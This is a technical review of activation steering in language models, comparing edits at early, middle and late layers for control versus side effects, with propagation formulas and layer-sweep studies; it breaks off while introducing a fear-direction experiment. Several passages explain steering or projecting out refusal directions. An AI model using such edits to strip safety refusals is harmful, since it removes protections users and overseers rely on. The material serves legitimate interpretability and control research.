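# Steering early or late layers of a language model: control against side effects

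## How steering works and how depth is measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or changing its weights. A researcher finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and pushes those numbers along or against that direction while the model produces text. The researcher can change the strength of the push from one prompt to the next. Language models process text in dozens of successive layers, and the push can be applied near the input, in the middle, or just before the model picks its next word. Researchers want to know whether the choice of layer trades control over the behaviour against damage to everything else the model does.

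### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one, a step called embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of four models that Raj (2026) steered in *How Far Can You Steer?*, each vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then works on each token by itself. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that for a token with vector h one layer does this:

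h ← h + Attention(Norm(h)), then h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

Researchers call the running vector h the residual stream. "Norm" rescales h to a standard length before a block reads it. Vu and Nguyen (2025) conclude in *Angular Steering* that, because of this rescaling, the blocks respond mainly to the direction of h and very little to its length. They also conclude that h tends to grow longer with depth as the updates accumulate, so a steering vector of fixed length is large relative to h in an early layer and small in a late one. Careful comparisons therefore use a relative dose, which is the length of the steering vector divided by the typical length of h.

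After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns h into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing the result by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the pass for the next one.

### Four kinds of edit

The commonest edit adds a vector to the stream at a chosen layer:

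h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient that sets its strength; a negative α steers in the opposite direction. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived the effect of α in a simplified transformer. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls, and tokens unrelated to the target concept peak before related ones. In a middle range of α, the wanted tokens are therefore more likely, but the output has not yet collapsed onto a handful of them. They checked these predictions on eleven real language models.

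A second edit removes a direction. If d is the direction scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·d)d

subtracts exactly as much of d as the stream contains. This has no coefficient to tune, but it also allows no half measures. It is also seldom a single-layer edit, since any later block can write the direction back in. When Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods, their version of this one removed the direction at every layer.

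Vu and Nguyen proposed rotation instead. They pick a plane in the space of activations, spanned by the behaviour's direction b₁ and a second direction b₂ at right angles to it. They leave everything outside the plane alone and turn the part inside it to a chosen angle θ:

h′ = h − Ph + r(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Ph is the part of h that lies in the plane, and r is the length of that part. The formula keeps the length of h the same. *Angular Steering* treats the two older edits as special cases of rotation, with removal as a turn of 90 degrees and addition as a turn of less than 180 degrees, provided a normalising step follows. *Selective Steering* (2026) reports that the earlier implementation of rotation failed even at well-chosen layers, and attributes this to the implementation not preserving length as the formula does.

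The last kind of edit leaves the residual stream alone and adds a constant to the scores of chosen tokens:

z′ = z + β

where z is the logit of a chosen token. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, used β = ±3 on the tokens for the answer labels in a logic test. Raising one token's logit by 3 multiplies its odds against all the others by e³, or about 20, so this is not a gentle nudge.

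The differences are easy to see in a stream of only two numbers, such as h = (3, 4), which has length 5. If the behaviour direction is (1, 0), adding two units of it gives (5, 4), which is longer than h. Projecting the direction out gives (0, 4), which is shorter. Rotating h all the way towards the direction gives (5, 0), which still has length 5. A logit edit leaves h unchanged.

### Where the steering vector comes from

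Most studies build v by difference in means. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give the example of making a model safer when a user asks it to run code. One runs a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model, records the residual stream at one layer for each prompt, averages the recordings within each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

v = (average over safe prompts) − (average over malicious prompts)

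What the two sets have in common cancels out, leaving v with all the average differences between them, including unintended ones. If the safe prompts also happen to be shorter, v will encode some information about length as well as safety.

Matched pairs reduce the influence of a question's topic on the steering vector. Raj used questions with two opposed answers each, one showing the behaviour and one not, and averaged the difference within each pair. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) came from 900 pairs, and the vector for refusal came from 275. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, but with pairs the question's topic cancels within each pair. Vu and Nguyen compared 416 harmful instructions with 512 harmless ones, without pairing them, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt.

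The recipe gives a different vector at every layer, and a vector computed at one layer can be added at another. Vu and Nguyen computed two candidate vectors per layer, chose the single candidate most similar to all the others, and used it throughout the network. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took directions learned at layer 50 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and added them at layer 33, where the results were better. Studies that compare early with late steering normally define depth by the layer where the vector is added.

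### Representation engineering

In October 2023, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider programme that steering belongs to and proposed studying models from the top down. Mechanistic interpretability, the older approach, tries to explain a network through its individual neurons and the circuits that connect them. Zou and colleagues started from the whole pattern of activity and looked for directions in it that correspond to honesty, harmlessness or the pursuit of power. Turner and colleagues had already steered models earlier that year, using vectors built from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues extended the idea to averages over many examples.

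The programme has two parts, reading and control. To read a concept, Zou and colleagues showed the model contrasting inputs, collected its activations, and looked for the one direction that best captured the differences. They usually did this with principal component analysis, which finds the main axis along which data vary. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models scored 32% on average when the answer they gave the highest probability was counted as their choice. A truthfulness direction read from their activations picked the right answer 57 to 61% of the time, depending on the examples used to find it.

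Control means changing the activations by adding a direction or projecting it out, as described above. Zou and colleagues warned that a direction that reads a concept accurately may still steer the model badly. For example, the residual stream at some layer can contain a correlate of honesty that later computation doesn't use. High reading accuracy at a layer is therefore weak evidence that intervening there will work well.

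### Control and side effects

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the aim of steering as a change in the target behaviour "with acceptable changes elsewhere". Control is how far the target behaviour moves. Side effects are all the unintended changes, such as lost accuracy, broken text or a shift in some other behaviour.

How researchers measure control and side effects affects their conclusions. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how clearly each response expressed the target concept, from 0 to 2. They used eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, school-style knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusal of harmless requests. They expressed each loss as a share of that measure's range and averaged the eleven, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. Gains on one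 measure can offset losses on another. Siu and colleagues instead squared each change, averaged the squares and took the root, so gains and losses both add to the score. A steered model that became better at reasoning and worse at resisting flattery could score near zero with the first method and badly with the second. The second seems the better default for safety work, because both changes are unintended.

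Yang and colleagues varied the strength of each adjustable method and found that stronger expression of the concept generally came with more side effects. The most effective method they highlight, which edits all layers at once, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller of two models, with a side-effect score of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the larger, with a score of 0.12. No steering method beat a well-written prompt on control without causing more side effects. Because strength affects both measures, one layer can appear to cause fewer side effects than another just because the edit there was weaker. Raj addresses this by setting a maximum acceptable loss of accuracy, called a capability budget, before choosing the strength.

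### Depth as a fraction

The same layer number can correspond to different depths in different models. Yang and colleagues steered two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and used layer 20 in both for methods that edit a single place. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model, which has 26 layers, and 48% of the way through the larger, which has 42. At most six layers of computation follow the edit in the smaller model and at most 22 in the larger, so comparing the two at layer 20 means comparing a late edit with a middle one.

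*DIAL* (2026) shows that a layer number that works well in one model can work poorly in another. The study trained an edit to imitate a teacher's outputs at each of several layers in the same two models. Layer 20 tied for best on the 9B model, but on the 2B model it scored 0.269 below layer 12, a large gap when a typical score is about 1.25. The 9B model's score also fell at greater depth, dropping 0.499 at layer 30, or 71% of its depth. The two models' results match much better by fraction of depth than by layer number, with the best layers at 46% of the 2B model's depth and 38 to 48% of the 9B model's. The match is only rough, because the loss at 71% of the larger model's depth was nearly twice the loss at 77% of the smaller model's.

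Studies also calculate fractional depth in slightly different ways. Yang and colleagues divide the layer number by the number of layers. Raj numbers layers from 0 and divides by the number of the last layer, which would put layer 20 at 80% depth in one of the two Gemma models and 49% in the other. *DIAL* lists layer 12 of 42 as 31%, which is consistent with dividing the 13 layers completed by 42. Differences of a few percentage points rarely matter.

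The boundaries between "early", "middle" and "late" layers vary. The simplest convention divides the network into thirds, but Yuan and Vlachos call the first 20% of layers early, the next 40% middle and the last 40% late. Layer 50 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B is 62.5% of the way through the network, so it is middle under the first convention and late under the second.

### Two intuitions about where to steer

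A common intuition is that early edits are powerful but disruptive. A vector added near the input stays in the residual stream, so every later block computes its update from the altered stream, and attention carries the change to other tokens. When Zou and colleagues edited several layers at once, changes to the early layers propagated and weakened the vectors they had computed in advance for the later ones. They addressed this by starting at the earliest layer and recomputing each vector after the edit below it. If the intuition is right, an early edit should cause more side effects than a late one that changes the behaviour by the same amount.

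The same later blocks could also counteract the edit. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* studies models that recover mid-answer after being steered off topic, and suggests that earlier edits leave more computation to process the disturbance and perhaps correct it. This was an after-the-fact guess about why layer 33 had suited the study better than layer 50. If it is right, an earlier edit does not necessarily have a stronger effect.

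The other intuition is that late edits have few side effects but are shallow, because little computation remains for them to disturb or work through. Yuan and Vlachos show that if the vector passes straight through the unembedding matrix W, the logits change by αvW, the same amount on every prompt. If v also lines up with the difference between two answer tokens, adding it amounts to adding a constant to their scores, which is the fourth kind of edit. This equality is exact only if nothing comes between the edit and W. In a real model, there is always a normalising step between them, and usually a few layers as well. On this view, a late edit should be good at changing which words come out, such as an apology at the start of a refusal, but poor at changing whatever led the model to them.

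Even late edits can have side effects. In the simplified transformer of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the edit is made directly before the unembedding, the latest possible point, and a large enough α still collapses the output onto a few tokens. A late edit that changes one word also changes the input to every layer on the next pass, so a model steered into opening with "Sure" then continues from that word.

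Many researchers steer the middle layers without testing early or late ones. *Steering by Influence* (2026) hypothesizes that the first layers compute what the tokens mean and the last layers turn the result back into tokens, so steering the middle layers should interfere with neither process. Siu and colleagues looked for steering directions only between the 25th and 80th percentiles of depth, citing earlier work that had found the middle layers more effective.

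## How an edit at one layer reaches the output

Both intuitions about depth concern what happens between the edited layer and the output. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so one can write this part of the network as a sum. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the sum in a few lines, and most of the theory of early and late steering follows from it.

### The propagation formula

Let h be the residual stream at the edited layer, with n layers still to come. Steering replaces h with

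s₀ = h + αv

Each remaining layer computes an update from the steered stream and adds it on:

s₁ = s₀ + F₁(s₀), then s₂ = s₁ + F₂(s₁), and so on up to sₙ

F₁ stands for everything the next layer adds, attention and feed-forward together. Substituting each line into the one after it gives the final state:

sₙ = h + αv + R(α), where R(α) = F₁(s₀) + F₂(s₁) + … + Fₙ(sₙ₋₁)

The model normalises sₙ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W to get the logits. Without steering, the final state would have been h + R(0), so steering changes it by

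αv + [R(α) − R(0)]

The term αv reaches the end of the residual stream from any layer, because later layers only add to the stream and can cancel αv only by adding its opposite. The bracket is the change in what the later layers add. It is zero if no layers follow the edit, and it has more terms the earlier the edit is made. Most of the disagreement about early and late steering is about this change.

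### Very large coefficients

Normalisation limits how large R(α) can get. In many current models, it divides the stream by its length, multiplies by √d, where d is the number of entries in the vector, and then rescales each entry by a fixed factor. In a model with 4,096 entries, the input to every block therefore has length 64 before that last step, whether α is 1 or 1,000,000. Because the input to each block is limited in size, so is the update it produces, and so is the sum of the n updates.

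The length of αv can grow without limit. Suppose that v has length 1 and that h and R(α) together never exceed a length of 500. At α = 50, the later layers could easily outweigh the edit. At α = 50,000, they contribute at most 1% as much as the edit does. The final normalisation then removes the excess length, and the logits approach W·Norm(v), which does not depend on the prompt, so the model would give almost the same next-token probabilities after a recipe as after a legal question.

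This happens at every depth. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the error of steered models when predicting a million tokens of web text. The error rose as α moved away from zero and then levelled off, as expected once the output stops depending on the input. They also looked at the ten most likely next tokens at α = 200. Steering towards joy produced words such as "happiness" and "laughter", and the words fitted the concept better when the edit was in a middle or late layer. This is probably because, in the limit, v goes almost straight through W, and a vector taken from an early layer is not yet in a form that W turns into related words.

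The ceiling says little about coefficients that people would actually use. At those strengths the bracket can be larger than αv itself.

### Edits close to the output

If the edit comes after the last layer, the bracket disappears. Only the final normalisation stands between the edit and the logits. Hold its divisor fixed at the unsteered value, call the resulting scale factor c, and absorb the rescaling of each entry into W. The logits then change by

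αc·Wv

Only c depends on the prompt, and only through the length of h. For two candidate tokens A and B, with rows w_A and w_B in W, the gap between their logits changes by αc(w_A − w_B)·v.

Take a model that must answer "yes" or "no" and puts 99% on "yes". The odds are 99 to 1, and the gap between the logits is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. An edit that lowers the gap by 3 leaves 1.6. The odds fall to 4.9 to 1, and the model now puts 83% on "yes". The question itself played no part in the calculation. The same edit has these effects at other levels of confidence:

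| "Yes" before | Gap before | Gap after | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | −2.6 | 7% |
| 90% | 2.2 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 95% | 2.9 | −0.1 | 49% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.9 | 98% |

The edit flips every "yes" in which the model had up to about 95% confidence, and no others. If the two tokens began a refusal and a compliant answer, an edit against refusal would flip the borderline refusals first, and those are not necessarily the mistaken ones.

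In practice, adding αv also changes the normalization divisor, because it changes the length of the residual stream vector. This scales the model's original logits up or down. The shift is nearly uniform only while αv is small relative to h.

The simplified transformer of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which has no layers after the edit, also gives a price for late steering. For small α, the model's average prediction error rises by about

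½α² × (average variance of M)

Here M is the amount by which one unit of steering raises each token's logit, up to a constant. The variance is over possible next tokens, weighted by their probability. Halving the coefficient reduces the harm to the model's predictions to a quarter. An edit that raised the logits of all plausible next tokens equally would do no harm, but only because it would have no effect, so even steering at the end of the network has some side effects. The result assumes that the model already predicts its training text perfectly, so any change makes its predictions worse.

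Steering for mathematical reasoning is an example of the late limit. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector at a time, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the accuracy gap between the untrained model and full training. Its largest effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

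So the late edit did act like a preference for particular words, but one opening word led the model into a better solution because every later token depends on the ones before it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding word was "Step" and the gain was much smaller. When that model always chose its most likely token, adding the word even worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector kept affecting later tokens, where it was no longer useful. It would take separate experiments to learn whether a direct logit edit can replace ordinary steering vectors in late layers.

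Moving the vector back one layer changes how it affects the output. In the Qwen model, the vector for the second-to-last layer produced a larger gain than the last-layer vector, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers let the vector bypass the final layer. Most of the extra gain came from that layer's feed-forward block, which responded to the edit by making words about procedure more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution".

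### Edits with many layers to come

Later layers' small responses to an edit compound. If each later layer adds 10% to the deviation it receives, the deviation grows to 1.3 times its original size after 3 layers and nearly 11 times after 25. If each layer instead cancels 10%, 73% of the deviation remains after 3 layers and only 7% after 25. An early edit can therefore end up much stronger or much weaker than a late one of the same initial size. Real layers also turn the deviation into new directions, so an edit that begins by strengthening one feature could end up changing how the model interprets the request.

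*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that a small perturbation around a single token grew rapidly in the first few layers, held steady through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. For small perturbations, the size of the response was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial perturbation. This proportionality must fail for large enough perturbations, because R(α) has a ceiling.

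Sinii and colleagues measured how the change made by each steering vector turned as it passed through every later layer. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. One layer after the edit, the change for an individual token still had a similarity of at least 0.8 to the average change. This similarity fell at deeper layers, though never below 0.3 in the Qwen model, and rose again near the output. The change arriving at a later layer was almost unrelated in direction to the vector trained for that layer. By the end of the network, though, the average changes produced by vectors at all layers except the last had similarities of 0.75 or more to one another. The last-layer vector's change had a similarity of only around 0.21 to the others.

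Early and middle edits thus reached a similar result through computation that the last-layer edit skipped. These vectors had an advantage over most steering vectors because training could fit each one to the layers after it. A steering vector computed as a difference in means doesn't account for those layers.

An attention block passes information between tokens by computing scores, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and values, which are the content it draws. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied refusal in three models, steering each at one layer and freezing either the scores or the values at their unsteered settings. Freezing the scores removed 8.83% of the steering effect on average, while freezing the values removed 64%. The steered models mostly drew on the same tokens as before but took different content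 from them. Cheng and colleagues added the steering vector at every token, so an edit at a single position might depend more on the scores.

An early edit passes through many layers before the output, but it can still shift the logits uniformly across prompts, as the late limit predicts for late edits. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to the tokens of one sentence in Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. At the first layer and the highest steering strength, the logit difference between "YES" and "NO" moved by 3.19 in favour of "YES". On control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, it moved by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

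The same early injections also carried specific information. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, it was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. Accuracy fell to chance for injections beyond layer 8. They attribute the drop both to attention needing enough remaining layers to bring the signal to the answer and to later layers weakening the disturbance. Dose may also have contributed, because they used vectors of the same length at every layer, which made the late injections relatively weaker.

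### How much later layers undo

The clearest case of correction comes from diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found that two such models keep an internal estimate of how much of the text is complete, and they steered that estimate. A shift at layer 6 of 32 had almost vanished by the final layers, except when the target was extreme. Steering at early layers affected the output about as much as a random vector of equal length did. Steering at late layers, such as layer 29, had the strongest effects.

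This may overstate what happens to refusal or honesty. Later layers can work out the number of blanks again from the input, and Rulli and colleagues conclude that the models recompute it several times. The input contains no comparable information about how willing a model should be to answer a request. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence that points the same way as theirs. It reports that when the few dimensions most closely tied to the next token were disturbed once, an eighth of the way through the network, later layers partly repaired the disturbance.

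Hardware faults show a weaker version of the effect. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in the activations of three models while they produced the first token of an answer. On a set of science questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored between 81.26% and 82.21% when the fault struck any of the first 29 layers, and between 80.16% and 80.39% when it struck one of the last three. Huang and colleagues interpret this as natural self-correction. But the model scored 85.20% without faults, so early faults lowered the score by 3 to 4 points and late ones by about 5. The later layers therefore absorbed only part of the damage. A steering vector should be harder to absorb than a flipped bit, because researchers choose its direction for its effect on behaviour and usually apply it at every token.

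Models also differ in how much they correct disturbances to their activations. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) fed five models text with typos and similar noise, and measured how far the activations at each layer diverged from those for clean text. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, between a fifth and three fifths of the initial divergence had disappeared by the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, almost none had disappeared for most kinds of noise, and the divergence grew with depth.

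Three methods of locating the layer responsible when noise made a model fail gave results at different depths. The first found the layer where the activations diverged most. The second found the layer where restoring the clean activations best rescued the answer, which tended to be early. The third found the layer where a small trained add-on, called an adapter, did most to repair the damage. In the two models where the rescue test worked reliably, rescue tended to work least in the layers that diverged most, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.88. Neighbouring layers are so alike that these correlations rest on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations.

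The adapter results are the most relevant to steering because an adapter, like a steering vector, changes the computation on every input, including those that were already fine. On clean text, the earliest adapters caused the most total disturbance in later layers, and the disturbance shrank as the adapter moved deeper. Labiosa and colleagues call this cascade disruption. On noisy grade-school math problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell 7.8 points with an adapter on layers 8 to 11 and rose 0.3 points with one on the last four layers. Llama 3 8B's score fell 6.4 points with an adapter on layers 5 to 9 and rose 1.1 points with one at the deepest position tested.

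That supports the intuition that early edits are disruptive, but the very first layers were not the worst place for them. Adapters there lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.6 points and the Llama model's by 2.5. Most of the damage also disappeared on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because errors have less chance to build up when the answer is a single token. A layer that looks harmless on a multiple-choice test could therefore still be a bad place to steer long answers.

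### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also recover from steering over the course of a text. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* documents this with 38 requests for explanations, in which models were steered towards unrelated topics, mostly along directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many features. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability and steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then explained probability while the steering continued.

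Such successful restarts occurred in 3.8% of the 70B model's steered answers and in less than 1% of those from each of four smaller models. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it would miss answers in which the model returned to the subject without explicitly restarting.

To test whether the model was sensing the edit or just reacting to its own words, the researchers gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. The copy restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of the copy's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering hinders recovery. It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic after restarting.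 Under steering, continuations scored 54.5 for relevance after a natural restart, 30.4 after an equally long on-topic passage from an unsteered model, and 8.7 with no such passage.

The evidence linking recovery to depth is weak. The guess that models can correct earlier edits more easily rests on the 70B model, which recovered more clearly when steered at layer 33 than at layer 50, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing a layer after seeing the results could bias the findings. For Gemma-2-27B they likewise tried two layers and kept the earlier one, where recovery was more common. If the guess is right, it also makes the models harder to compare, since they steered the 70B model 41% of the way through and three of the smaller ones about 60% of the way through. Depth can't fully explain the differences, because Gemma-2-27B, steered at 48%, still recovered less than 1% of the time. A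 restart prompted by words already in the text could also follow an edit at any layer.

### Predictions and open questions

The formula's predictions are firmest at the extremes. With few layers left and a moderate coefficient, steering should shift the gap between two answers' scores by nearly the same amount on every prompt, so the model's confidence before steering should predict which answers flip. With a large enough coefficient, the output should stop depending on the prompt, whichever layer is edited. Because more layers follow an early edit, it can do more to change how the model interprets a request, but it can also disturb more unrelated computation.

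The formula does not predict which of those effects will be larger. The bracket R(α) − R(0) has no fixed sign, and the noise experiments suggest that it can reinforce the edit in one model and cancel it in another. The formula also does not separate the part of the bracket that changes the target behaviour from the part that does damage, so it can't identify a best layer or show that the middle of the network is a good compromise. It describes a single pass, while refusals and lies span many tokens, each of which feeds into the next. Settling these questions requires experiments that repeat the same edit at many layers with comparable strength.

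## Layer sweeps and the problem of comparing equal strengths

A layer sweep repeats the same intervention at one layer after another and compares the results. Many sweeps measure only how much steering changes the target behaviour, and not text quality or capability. Even by that measure, the best layers differ from sweep to sweep. Some of this variation reflects real differences in where models use information, and some comes from steering more strongly at some layers than at others.

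### Three sweeps with different answers

Developers often test chatbots on language models that simulate users, but these models tend to write like assistants. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for a direction to make them write more like people. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on hundreds of real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and took the difference in means. They then steered at each layer while the model wrote requests for 100 tasks, and another model rated how user-like each request was, from 1 to 5.

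Without steering, the average rating was 1.51. Steering at layers 11 to 13 raised it by about 2 points, more than a prompt asking for user-like messages did. At the highest strength, the average over all layers was only 2.01, so most layers had much less effect. Steering in the opposite direction at layer 11 lowered the rating to 1.05. Jeong and colleagues made every push a fixed share of the residual stream's length, from 10 to 30%, so a shorter stream at layers 11 to 13 doesn't explain the peak. They saw a similar pattern in two other models.

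In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or a typically White name. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.3% of those with typically White names. Inside the model, though, the average difference between the groups grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last.

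The researchers took 32 approved applications with typically White names and steered them towards the other group, using each layer's own difference vector multiplied by up to 40. At layers 18 to 24, the strongest push turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering earlier or later layers had little effect, even though the late vectors were far longer. The difference vector was about 1% of the stream's length at both layer 24 and layer 46, so multiplying it by 40 gave a push of about 40% at each. A weak push therefore doesn't explain the late failure. More likely, the layers after 46 no longer used this information to decide.

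In the final layer, the difference shrank to a length of about 8. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a fail-safe that suppresses the racial signal. But the vectors for the paired applications pointed in slightly less similar directions there than before, so the model may instead have rescaled the whole stream.

The same experiment gave different results in other models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the sensitive layers were later. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the sensitive layers pushed the combined probability of the two permitted answers below 50%, so the model had mostly stopped answering the question. Middle layers are therefore not the sensitive ones in every model, even for a single task.

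In a third sweep, pushes of the same magnitude had less effect in deeper layers than in early ones. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, steered LLaVA-Next 7B, a model that answers questions about images. Each image enters its language model as a series of image tokens. The researchers built 50 vectors from random pairs of image categories and added them only to these tokens. Steering a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", for example, made the model describe an outdoor picnic.

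To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set the stream to zero at every image token, one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference to their coherence, apparently because the text tokens already contained the necessary image information. Zeroing erases everything the image tokens hold, so this test doesn't depend on the choice of coefficient. However, a coherence score mostly measures whether text is well formed, so a fluent description of the wrong thing could still score well. The result also depends as much on which tokens are edited as on depth, since a late edit to the text tokens might still work.

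### Why the residual stream gets longer

Each block adds an update u to the stream h, and the new length follows from

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·u + ‖u‖²

If the update is at right angles to the stream, the middle term is zero and the stream gets longer. When every such update is 30% as long as the stream, each one multiplies the stream's length by √1.09, or about 1.044. After 40 updates, the stream is about 5.6 times its original length. Updates that point partly along the stream lengthen it faster, and only updates that point far enough against it shorten it.

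The model learns to write longer updates in later layers, so updates can grow with the stream. Every block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so a late block needs a longer update to have the same influence as an early one. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports roughly exponential growth in several models. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average length rose about a hundredfold, from 9.26 to 941.86. The study labels the second measurement "layer 31", but the model has only 16 layers, so the study may have counted the two blocks in each layer separately.

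Length also varies between tokens at the same layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured it in seven models in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. In the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, lengths were fairly uniform across prompts, but in Gemma they varied much more. The first token of a prompt also had an unusual length in Llama and Qwen. A fixed coefficient can therefore be a large push for one token and a small push for another.

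### What a fixed coefficient does to a sweep

Suppose a steering vector has length 8 and is perpendicular to the residual stream. A researcher adds it at an early layer, where the stream has length 20, and then at a late layer, where the stream has length 188.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stream | 20 | 188 |
| Relative dose | 40% | 4.3% |
| Change in the stream's direction | 21.8° | 2.4° |
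| Length of stream after steering | 21.5 | 188.2 |
| Vector length needed for a 40% dose | 8 | 75.2 |

The blocks respond mainly to the direction of their input, so the early push is about nine times as strong as the late one. Even if the two layers were equally sensitive, an uncorrected sweep would make early steering look powerful and disruptive and late steering look weak and harmless, which are the two common intuitions about depth.

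A fixed coefficient can also make late layers look better. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B to improve its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Later layers generally gave higher accuracy, and large coefficients did the most harm in early layers. The paper attributes this difference to the growth of the residual stream across layers, which changes the effect of the same coefficient. Its sweep can't show whether later layers would still have done better if the coefficients had been scaled to the size of the stream at each layer.

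The same problem affects comparisons between models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tried to steer models towards concepts such as Paris. Across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the same raw coefficient produced a push of 12 to 27% of the stream, with no consistent relation to model size. Larger models appeared easier to steer when the researchers used raw coefficients, a fixed layer and a simple measure of success. The trend was no longer significant once they corrected any one of the three.

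### Ways to make strengths comparable

The usual correction is to set the steering vector's length as a fraction of the residual stream's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) scales the vector separately for each token, as do Jeong and colleagues. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses the average length over the image tokens it edits. That study found that some directions could be used to detect a concept accurately in its Qwen-based models but did not change the output at any tested strength. Failure at every tested strength is much stronger evidence that a direction doesn't work than failure at one.

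Raj keeps the raw coefficient but also reports the relative dose. He first rescales all the behaviour vectors at a layer to their average length, so that coefficients are comparable between behaviours at that layer. Relative doses are comparable between layers and models.

Pushes that are the same share of the stream's length can change its direction by different amounts. A 40% push at right angles to the stream turns it by about 22 degrees, but the same push along the stream's direction only makes it longer. Aparin and Gaintseva therefore recommend controlling the angle and the length separately. In their tests, classifiers could recognise concepts from the stream's direction almost as well as from the full activations, but performed near chance when given only its length.

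The stream's length still affected the quality of the text. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned the stream strongly towards a concept, also making it 20% longer reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer stream has more room for information other than the concept. Another possible reason is that a longer stream gives less weight to the updates of later blocks, which are responding to an unusual input.

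### The case for using the natural contrast

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) argues for a different unit of steering strength, the average difference between the model's activations on two kinds of example. The study used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model flagged only 27% of the unsafe buildings, so Zhou tried to make it more cautious by adding a fear direction, the difference in means between frightening and neutral scenes.

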